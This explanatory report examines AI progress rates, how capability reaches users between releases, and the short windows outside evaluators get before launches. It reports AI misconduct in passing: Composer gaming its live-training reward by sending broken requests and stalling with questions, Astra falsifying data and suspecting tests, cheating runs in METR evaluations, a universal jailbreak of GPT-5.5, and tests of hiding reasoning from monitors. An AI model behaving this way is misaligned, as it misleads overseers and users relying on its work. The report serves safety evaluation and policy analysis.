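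Most of the doubt is about the code itself. In METR's trial, programmers using AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for the same sort of task, though this central estimate is uncertain. If the same holds at Anthropic, its real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates that researchers' output has risen by a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may be writing some programs that nobody would have bothered with before AI made them easy or fun to make.

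Even a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't double the pace of AI progress, because ideas need testing and tests need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* supplies a model of this step, in which the pace of progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Research compute" here means the computing power that a lab spends on experiments. Holding it fixed gives the following results.

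| Assumption | Researchers' output | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 8 times faster, fixed proportions | 1.78× | 1.37× |
| 8 times the code, AI code 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08× | 1.40–1.50× |
| 8 times the code, of the old quality | 2.83× | 1.77× |
| What a doubled pace would require | 3.52× | 2.00× |

The bottleneck objection is therefore right that the eightfold figure greatly overstates the speed-up, but the effect is still not small. All the rows assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also sped up the rest of the work by 30%, the simple model's 2.83 would become 3.22 and progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are estimates, and a lab where experiments matter more than labour would gain less.

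### What else could explain the pace

More productive researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, so a lab has good reason to buy it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up to below half. In Redwood's model, a lab that keeps research compute fixed has to make its labour 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. If it also doubles research compute, it only needs to double labour productivity. METR ruled out growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli's argument also bears on Anthropic's threshold, which excludes progress that comes from more compute. The effects of AI and compute are hard to separate, because the lab may have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive.

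The speed-up may also have come partly from a training method that Anthropic adopted late. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain the first change, so they may not be needed to explain the second. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public score rose about five points between February and September 2025, then more than 15 in the next eight months. The industry as a whole, though, did not speed up a second time. By mid-August 2026 the best public score was about two points below the trend that began in 2024, well within the normal scatter. This is good evidence that Anthropic was partly catching up, but weaker evidence against an effect from coding agents, since the index leaves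 out models that labs keep for themselves.

In spring 2026, Todd reached a similar view of Mythos Preview, which seemed to pack six months of Anthropic's usual progress into about two. Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He thought the jump was more likely to come from an unusually large training run or a period of catching up. METR's later study had far better data and found a larger role for AI assistance, but it covered a period when the agents were much stronger.

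None of these studies estimates how much competition contributes to the pace. Competition works largely through compute, algorithms and AI assistance, so it can't simply be added to them as a separate factor. Sales of coding tools help pay for computing power, which Kwa estimates is tripling each year. In Redwood's model, tripling research compute alone makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Rivals also copy one another's methods, and if nostalgebraist is right, that is how reasoning training came to speed up Anthropic a year after OpenAI. But labs that hide their methods, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, force rivals to repeat the same experiments.

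The evidence that competition matters is strongest for release dates, where SpaceXAI's launch memo shows directly that the company was watching its rivals. The evidence favours reasoning training as the main cause of the 2024 change in the underlying rate of progress. AI assistance probably explains a substantial part of Anthropic's later change, with estimates ranging from less than half to about 80%. A lab with no rivals would have had the same technical means, but probably less money and less reason to use them so quickly.

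## How does new capability reach users between major model releases?

Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 ten to twelve weeks apart, but coding agents change much more often. A company can train an existing model further, improve the harness, put hundreds of agents on one job or cut the price. Any of these can let users do something they could not do, or could not afford, a month earlier. The fastest changes take hours, and most arrive without a new system card.

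### Training an existing model further

A developer can make a better model to sell by repeating or extending the later stages of training on an existing base model, which has already learned to predict text from a vast amount of it. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 two months later. Cursor says both start from the same checkpoint, and that 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went into training after that checkpoint.

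According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2 with continued pretraining to improve its knowledge of code, then with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, and that it came third on an independent index of coding agents.

Developers can also specialise a model through further training. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for finding and patching software vulnerabilities. Such training can make a model better at this work or just less likely to refuse it, and safety evaluators have to check for both.

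Frontier labs normally rerun safety evaluations when they give an updated model a new version number, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. This is less customary among toolmakers. Cursor's report introduces Composer 2 with scores from three benchmarks, all of which test coding ability.

### Learning from live use

Composer also changes between numbered versions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains the model on its users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns signs such as a kept edit or an unhappy reply into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and, if quality has not dropped, releases it to users and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

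Most reinforcement learning for coding happens in simulated projects, which can copy a programmer's computer quite well but are much worse at copying the programmer. Training on data from real users avoids that problem. The cycle of releasing a model and collecting data from its users has to be short because training works best on data from the current version of the model. Cursor's cycle was even shorter for an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as the user types. Rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

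The measured gains are small. In tests on users of Auto, Cursor's automatic model selector, edits by an improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the project 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. But ten successive gains of 2.28% would compound to 25%, even though no single step would look like a new model.

Live training can also teach bad habits. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending broken requests on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward. Neither habit was dangerous, but the same process could teach a dangerous one. The reward is the same whether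 an edit survives because the user liked it or because the user never looked at it.

Jackson and colleagues say the tests before each release check that the model has not become worse, and they mention no safety test. A thorough safety test would not fit into the release cycle. METR needs one to two weeks for a single time-horizon measurement, and Cursor could ship between 33 and 67 checkpoints in that time at full speed. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would increase the number of models in use at once.

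### New versions of the harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted 10 to 18 releases a week for popular coding harnesses. No developer could repeat a full safety evaluation that often. Most of these programs update themselves or prompt the user to update.

How much ability a harness adds is disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. The gap was wider in the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells security software. GPT-5.5 produced working code on 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in OpenAI's own Codex.

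Most such comparisons use a single run in each harness. Because an agent's score varies between runs even if nothing has changed, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated their runs of seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Switching harness typically changed the result on 13% of 45 hard tasks, and rerunning the same harness typically changed 13% too. No harness was consistently best.

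OpenCode was an exception with two models. It trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit, and it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the general result. Across 642 tasks and three open-weight models, harness choice explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved, compared with 2.7% for model choice.

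Harnesses have a much clearer effect on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. Newer versions aren't necessarily better. Liu and Han cite a study of one harness in which 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use.

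A harness helps most when it removes something that was limiting the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, the text it can take in at once. A harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Frontier models can take in far more text, but a task that lasts for days can still reach their limit. So the average update probably adds little ability, but an evaluator can't tell beforehand which updates will add a lot.

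### Many agents on one job

Early in 2026, Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. The result worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished. In July, the company tried a rebuilt system on another large job: recreating SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*).

Cursor gave the agents the 835-page manual but withheld the source code, the tests and internet access. "Planner" agents broke the goal into progressively smaller pieces, and "worker" agents wrote the code for each piece. This division kept planners from filling their context with details and meant that workers didn't have to keep track of the whole project. Cursor then scored the result on a test the agents did not know about, which consisted of millions of database queries with known answers.

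Cursor ran its old and new systems with the same models and time limit. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the new system scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, while the old one scored between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new system eventually reached 100%. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits within two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. Cursor improved coordination by having agents record design decisions in shared documents and a neutral agent settle conflicts.

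The choice of models made little difference to quality but a great deal to cost, as The Decoder's figures show:

| Planner | Workers | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Cursor chose the task and ran the tests itself. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, even though they could not open it during the task. Most commercial projects also lack a complete manual and millions of ready-made tests. The comparison between the two systems is still informative because both used the same models, and better coordination alone turned a failing run into a successful one.

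Cursor has used the same kind of system to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software, so the gain in coordination matters for security too. The agents had learned to leave core code alone when working with people, but Cursor let them change code outside their assigned areas and break things on purpose. That was harmless in an experiment, but a safety test of one agent working alone would not show how a thousand of them use such freedom. And when Anthropic's model plans and Cursor's model carries out the plan, each company's tests cover only its own model.

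### New models in an existing editor

An editor that offers models from several labs can add a new one within about a day. Haynes (2026), of Endor Labs, tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on 16 April, within hours of its release, and in Cursor the next day. In Cursor it wrote working code on 91.1% of tasks and secure code on 22.9%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had scored 84.4% and 7.8% in the same editor, so Cursor users could get that improvement by switching models in a menu.

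The lab will normally have tested a model before another company adds it to a code editor, and filters on the lab's own servers keep working when requests come from that editor. But the tools and permissions around the model change. If the editor's maker adds the model within a day of its release, it has time only for quick automated tests of the new combination, unless it had early access. Users of an automatic selector such as Auto may not know that the model has changed.

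### Building on another company's model

Composer 2 and 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. After reports about Composer's origin, Moonshot stated that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that starting from an open model let Cursor skip the first stage of training, get a useful product to users quickly, and then adapt it to the way they worked.

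Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, including to stop it from refusing requests. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi, and added so much training that any tests Moonshot ran on Kimi are weak evidence about Composer 2.5.

A company can also copy abilities from a model whose weights it does not have, through distillation. It sends a large number of tasks to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers. It then trains a "student" model to give those answers a high probability. If x is the task and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training tries to minimise:

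loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, based on the task and the tokens before it. The loss would reach zero only if the student were certain to write exactly what the teacher wrote.

A coding agent's saved answers include its searches, tool requests and responses to failed tests, so the student can learn from how the agent works as well as from its finished code. The company can run the code and keep only the attempts that passed. The student then benefits from trial and error that the teacher's developer paid for. But successful coding sessions contain few refusals, so the student may learn the teacher's skills without learning when to refuse. The teacher's developer can't test the student and may not know it exists.

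Lin says Cursor's agents have produced billions of tokens of synthetic training data. Training a model on such data is distillation if another model wrote it, and this is easy to do in a system that mixes models from several labs. OpenAI had this risk in mind when it threatened to cut Cursor off after SpaceX bought the company.

### Falling prices

A price cut leaves the model exactly as it was, but it changes what a user with a limited budget can do. Suppose an attempt at some task costs $100 and succeeds one time in ten. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

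1 − 0.9ⁿ

With $100, the user can make one attempt, which has a 10% chance of success. After an 80% price cut, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 Luna, the same $100 would pay for five attempts and raise the chance to 41%. After a 13-fold fall in price, it would pay for 13 attempts and raise the chance to 75%. Hacking nearly meets these conditions, since an attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit worked.

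*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score falls thirteen-fold a year, based on five benchmarks. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent per question. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An ability that only a well-funded group can afford at release can therefore become affordable to many more people within a few months.

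Roodman and Bye's figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, so it may not apply to coding agents. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. In its index of more than 3,000 models, quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. The buyer's cost per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. The two estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Roodman and Bye's figure is more relevant to misuse, because a determined attacker would look for the cheapest adequate model.

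Most of the long-run fall in prices comes from new, cheaper models, which a lab can test when it releases them. A price cut like Luna's comes with no new model, so the lab has no obvious occasion to run a test. Lower prices also let evaluators run more attempts for the same money, though tests that need human experts don't get cheaper.

### A January test in March

In a hypothetical case, a lab tests a model in January in a simple harness with a command line. The model can take at most 100 steps, and a person approves each command. By March, customers are using the same weights in a new harness with web search and memory. The model can now take 1,200 steps, and a second program approves most of its actions. Only some of the January findings still hold.

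| January finding | Status in March |
|---|---|
| Refused 98% of harmful requests in a plain chat window | Holds for chat, unknown for the agent |
| Wrote working exploits for 6 of 40 software flaws | Holds as a minimum |
| Could not break into a practice network in 100 steps | No longer shows that it can't |
| Obeyed 2% of malicious instructions hidden in files | Needs a new test |
| Attempted one destructive action per 10,000 steps, and reviewers stopped 90% of them | Both figures need a new test |

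The first finding still applies to the model in a chat window, where nothing has changed, but it is little evidence of how the agent will behave. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with the scientific agents built around them and concluded that a model's good safety score is no evidence that the agent will behave the same way.

The exploit result still holds because an attacker who has access to the model can rebuild the January harness. Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that the attacker would find about six flaws again, though not necessarily the same six. The failure to break into the network may not hold under a different harness, because the model was limited to 100 steps and had no web search. Lewis's experiment shows that the same weights can solve many more tasks when a harness removes an obstacle.

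It is unknown whether the change makes hidden instructions more or less likely to succeed. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), the share of successful attacks on the same model varied more than fourfold between harnesses, and the safest model in one harness was not the safest in another. A fourfold change could turn January's 2% into 8% or 0.5%. Web search also gives attackers more places to hide instructions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the harness matters more for the safety of strong models than of weak ones, so this problem may grow as models improve. A harness can also make a model safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites researchers who improved safety by 79.4% by searching for better multi-agent designs.

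Longer running time and wider permissions multiply each other's effect on the risk of damage from destructive actions. In January, the model attempted a destructive action in about 1% of full-length sessions, and reviewers let through a tenth of these, so about 0.1% of sessions ended in damage. Suppose the model is no more likely to attempt one at any given step in March. With 1,200 steps, it makes at least one attempt in 11% of sessions. If the second program stops only half of the attempts, about 6% of sessions end in damage, nearly 60 times the January figure.

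An evaluator could save time by first repeating the automated tests in both harnesses. Running the January harness twice would show how much the scores vary by chance, and so whether the March harness made a difference. The few available experts could then work on the network attack, where the old result is least reassuring.

### Does access lead to effects?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society changes at the speed of people and organisations. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. On this view, a new checkpoint every five hours gives people access to an ability long before that ability has much effect on the world.

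There is good evidence that human review remains a bottleneck in programming, even with much better models. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in commercial use took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure fixes for about $10 each, but that the same run required roughly $7,800 of human review because someone had to read every patch to find out which ones were secure.

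Coding agents have nonetheless spread quickly, as Cursor's revenue shows. An organisation may take months to approve a tool, but new versions of the harness then arrive as automatic updates. The Decoder also reports that 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, as part of moving Bun, a popular programming tool, to another programming language. The objection is therefore weaker for coding than for medicine, where the law requires slow steps.

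It is weaker still for misuse, because a criminal needs only one working exploit and doesn't have to get approval from an IT department or review every patch. So far, though, the evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues here too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after Fable 5 came out in June. Fable's safeguards may partly explain this, as may defenders using the same models to repair their software first.

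## How long do outside evaluators get before a release?

Developers often let outside evaluators test their major releases, but usually for only a few days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

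Findings from outside evaluators still have some use after a release, but before it the developer can strengthen a filter, restrict the model to vetted customers or hold it back without taking anything away from existing users.

### Documented windows since GPT-4

Many developers don't disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model, so the record is incomplete and may not represent the industry. Much of it comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals, so the entries below that rely on it alone are less certain. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and the Mythos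 5.1 figure comes from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Documented time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before; length of access unstated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
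| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 10 weeks, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days of testing | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | METR, miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's | miclchen |
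| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 weeks of work | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | miclchen |
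| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |

Evaluation windows have not shrunk steadily. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and four weeks with GPT-5 six months later. But no documented window since has come close to four weeks, and most in 2026 lasted about a week or less. The evaluators also do different work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, can quickly run a prepared set of questions on a new model, whereas Apollo may have to design a new experiment.

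With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic gave access to similar American organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern inside the British government. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggests that this may have been a single decision rather than a policy, because the institute had tested Mythos Preview in April and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. The institute later tested Mythos 5.2, which supports that reading.

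Some developers give outside evaluators no time before a release. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 publications between March 2023 and November 2025. METR worked with the developer on ten of them. The other three cover open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without help from the companies.

### Access, work and time to act

An evaluator can't spend the whole period between first access and release on testing, because the developer needs time to respond to the results. miclchen's dates for o1-preview and GPT-5, and METR's own log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, make it possible to separate testing time from response time.

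| | o1-preview | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR gets first access | 3 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| Testing ends or first results reach OpenAI | 9 September | 1 August | 14 November |
| OpenAI releases the model | 12 September | 7 August | 19 November |
| Time to test | 6 days | 22 days | 10 days |
| Time left to act | 3 days | 6 days | 5 days |

METR had less than the full ten days of useful testing time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It began with an early checkpoint and received another on 7 November, but didn't learn that the second was the final one until 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. It collected all the results in its published report after the warning, except for a few that it labels as coming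 from the early checkpoint.

A few days before release may be enough to adjust a filter, but they are hardly enough to retrain a model and let outsiders test it again. The UK institute had this problem with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks for hacking, but the institute could not properly test that version. Blocking known attacks is good evidence that a repair works against those attacks, but skilled people have to try again to find out whether a slightly different attack would succeed.

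### What fills 20 business days

The EU Code, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure but applies it to "substantially novel systems". Neither sets a minimum for every release. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks, or about 20 business days, before its release. The UK institute had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6.

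Evaluators first have to connect the model to their harness and check that it can use the tools and has enough tokens to work with. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that OpenAI's interface made the harness use more tokens per action, so it allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far.

After the runs finish, people have to check them. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff judged that 14 were cheating. Staff also read many of the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The correction did not change METR's conclusion, but a 28% error could change the conclusion about a model close to a danger threshold.

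Evaluators next try other prompts and harnesses. METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness as well as its own, but could not complete a like-for-like comparison. If the existing tests don't fit the new model, evaluators have to adapt them or design new ones, which can take much longer than four weeks. A customer asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built from serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that buying the details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

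Finally, evaluators repeat the important tests on the checkpoint that the developer will release, write up the results and send them to the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

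Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. Even a developer with unlimited access to its own model can take time to find mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. It also retired a biology test, partly because the name of a setting revealed how many of the answers were right and some versions of the model had detected this.

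Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators, and the release may slip. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a good deal in 20 business days, so outsiders who start early may test something quite different from the product. Waiting for the finished model avoids this but delays the release.

### What short windows leave out

Apollo decided that it could not say enough about Claude Opus 4.6 to justify a formal assessment. According to miclchen, Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, but Apollo indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Its decision left the public without an independent view of whether Opus 4.6 was deceptive. A formal assessment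 based on inadequate tests might have been worse, since readers could have taken it as reassurance.

Apollo did publish results for Astra. For two of its three days it could run a very large number of tests and read the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run only 100 tests of Astra, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one case:

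1 − (1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ = 0.16

For automated tests, then, a high usage limit can make up for some of the missing days, but it can't replace the time people need to think. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much effort it put into its answers. Apollo concluded that, with so much suspicion and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Better evidence would require experiments that Astra doesn't recognise as tests, which people need time to design.

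The UK institute also had limited time with Astra. It completed four tests of whether the model has abilities that could help it hide its reasoning from a monitor, but could not complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent, which are more relevant to a coding tool.

Usage limits make some windows even shorter in practice. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. They often have to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose a test needs 385 runs, as METR's did, and each run uses five million tokens, for a total of about 1.9 billion. If the developer allows a million tokens a minute, a single tester would finish in about 32 hours. Four testers sharing the limit equally would each need more than five days, so none would finish in a three-day window.

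Tests are getting longer because agents now work on longer tasks. OpenAI's own experts had Astra try to break into a well-protected browser without help, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. An outside team with three days could have completed both runs and had 31 hours left for setting up, spotting the mistake and checking the result. It could have run other tests in parallel, but it could not have started the second run until somebody noticed the missing protections.

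Evaluators can learn more in a short window if developers give them deeper access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can estimate its performance directly instead of collecting many samples. Access to a version without safeguards, such as the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR, also saves time. Deeper access increases the risk of leaking trade secrets or security details, but Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of that risk with technical and legal controls.

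### How many teams would four-week tests need?

Suppose five labs each release a model every six weeks, and one team of evaluators spends four weeks on each release. The average number of teams at work is then:

5 labs × 4 weeks ÷ 6 weeks = 3.3

Six weeks is close to the average gap between OpenAI's releases in the winter of 2025–26. It released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, an average of 39 days apart. The calculation assumes that one team can cover every risk, that it moves straight from one model to the next, and that releases arrive evenly, and each of these assumptions understates the load.

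Different organisations tested Astra for biological risk, hacking and deception. If each subject needs its own team, the number of teams needed triples to 10. Uneven releases raise it further. If each lab has a model in testing two-thirds of the time and the labs' schedules are independent, all five will have one in testing at once (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the time. A pool of four teams for each subject would then have to turn one lab away or make it wait. Real releases also bunch together. At least five frontier models came out between 17 November and 11 December 2025, two of them from OpenAI. With four-week tests, all five would have been in testing at once for several days in mid-November.

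If each of the 10 teams had 10 members, paying all 100 people would take only a small share of the companies' revenue, so the cost of staff alone can't explain the short windows. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that windows are short and access is limited because developers let evaluators in voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that insists on four weeks may lose access altogether.

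A lab could still release a model every six weeks if outsiders tested each one for four weeks, because it can train the next model during the tests. Each model would arrive four weeks later. But the median lead on Epoch AI's capability index lasts 48 days, so a lab that waited while its rivals did not could lose more than half of that time.

### Do small steps need less testing?

The best defence of short windows is that most new models differ only a little from the one before. If evaluators tested the last model thoroughly, they may only have to show that the new one is not much more capable. METR made a similar argument when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5.

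METR first compared the new model with GPT-5. The new model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up 18% from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes about 15 weeks earlier. Like GPT-5, it failed all five attempts at each of two very long programming tasks. METR then asked OpenAI whether anything about the model's training or tools could make these results misleading, and OpenAI's answers gave no cause for concern.

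METR then projected how capable OpenAI's models would be six months later. It deliberately made the projection aggressive, for example by assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The worst case for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It judged that an agent at that level would still be too unreliable to make AI research ten times as fast, or to keep itself running while people tried to shut it down. Agents also tend to do worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, which gave METR a further margin.

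This is a good argument, and following it would save a lot of work. With a release every six weeks, about four fall within six months, so one careful evaluation could cover all of them if somebody checks that each new model is still on the trend. This is also consistent with AEF-1, which calls for 20 business days only for substantially novel systems. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for larger jumps.

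The argument weakens over several steps. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 105 days, a little faster than METR's January 2026 estimate. It then grows by a factor of 2^(42/105), about 1.3, in six weeks (42 days), and by a factor of 2^(252/105), about 5.3, over six such steps.

| Six-week steps since the full test | Growth in time horizon | Horizon, starting from 2 h 42 min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 3 h 34 min |
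| 2 | 1.7× | 4 h 42 min |
| 4 | 3.0× | 8 h 11 min |
| 6 | 5.3× | 14 h 15 min |
| 8 | 9.2× | 24 h 49 min |

Each release in the table looks like a small improvement on the one before, but the eighth is well past the 20 hours on which METR based its reassurance. With a doubling time of 130 days, closer to METR's January estimate, the factors would be about 1.25 for one step and 3.8 for six, which would delay the danger only somewhat.

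Claude Opus 4.6 came out 11 weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a time horizon of about 14 hours, already above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as its worst case for April. The comparison is rough because METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since added tasks to its test. It still suggests that a six-month forecast can go out of date in less than three months.

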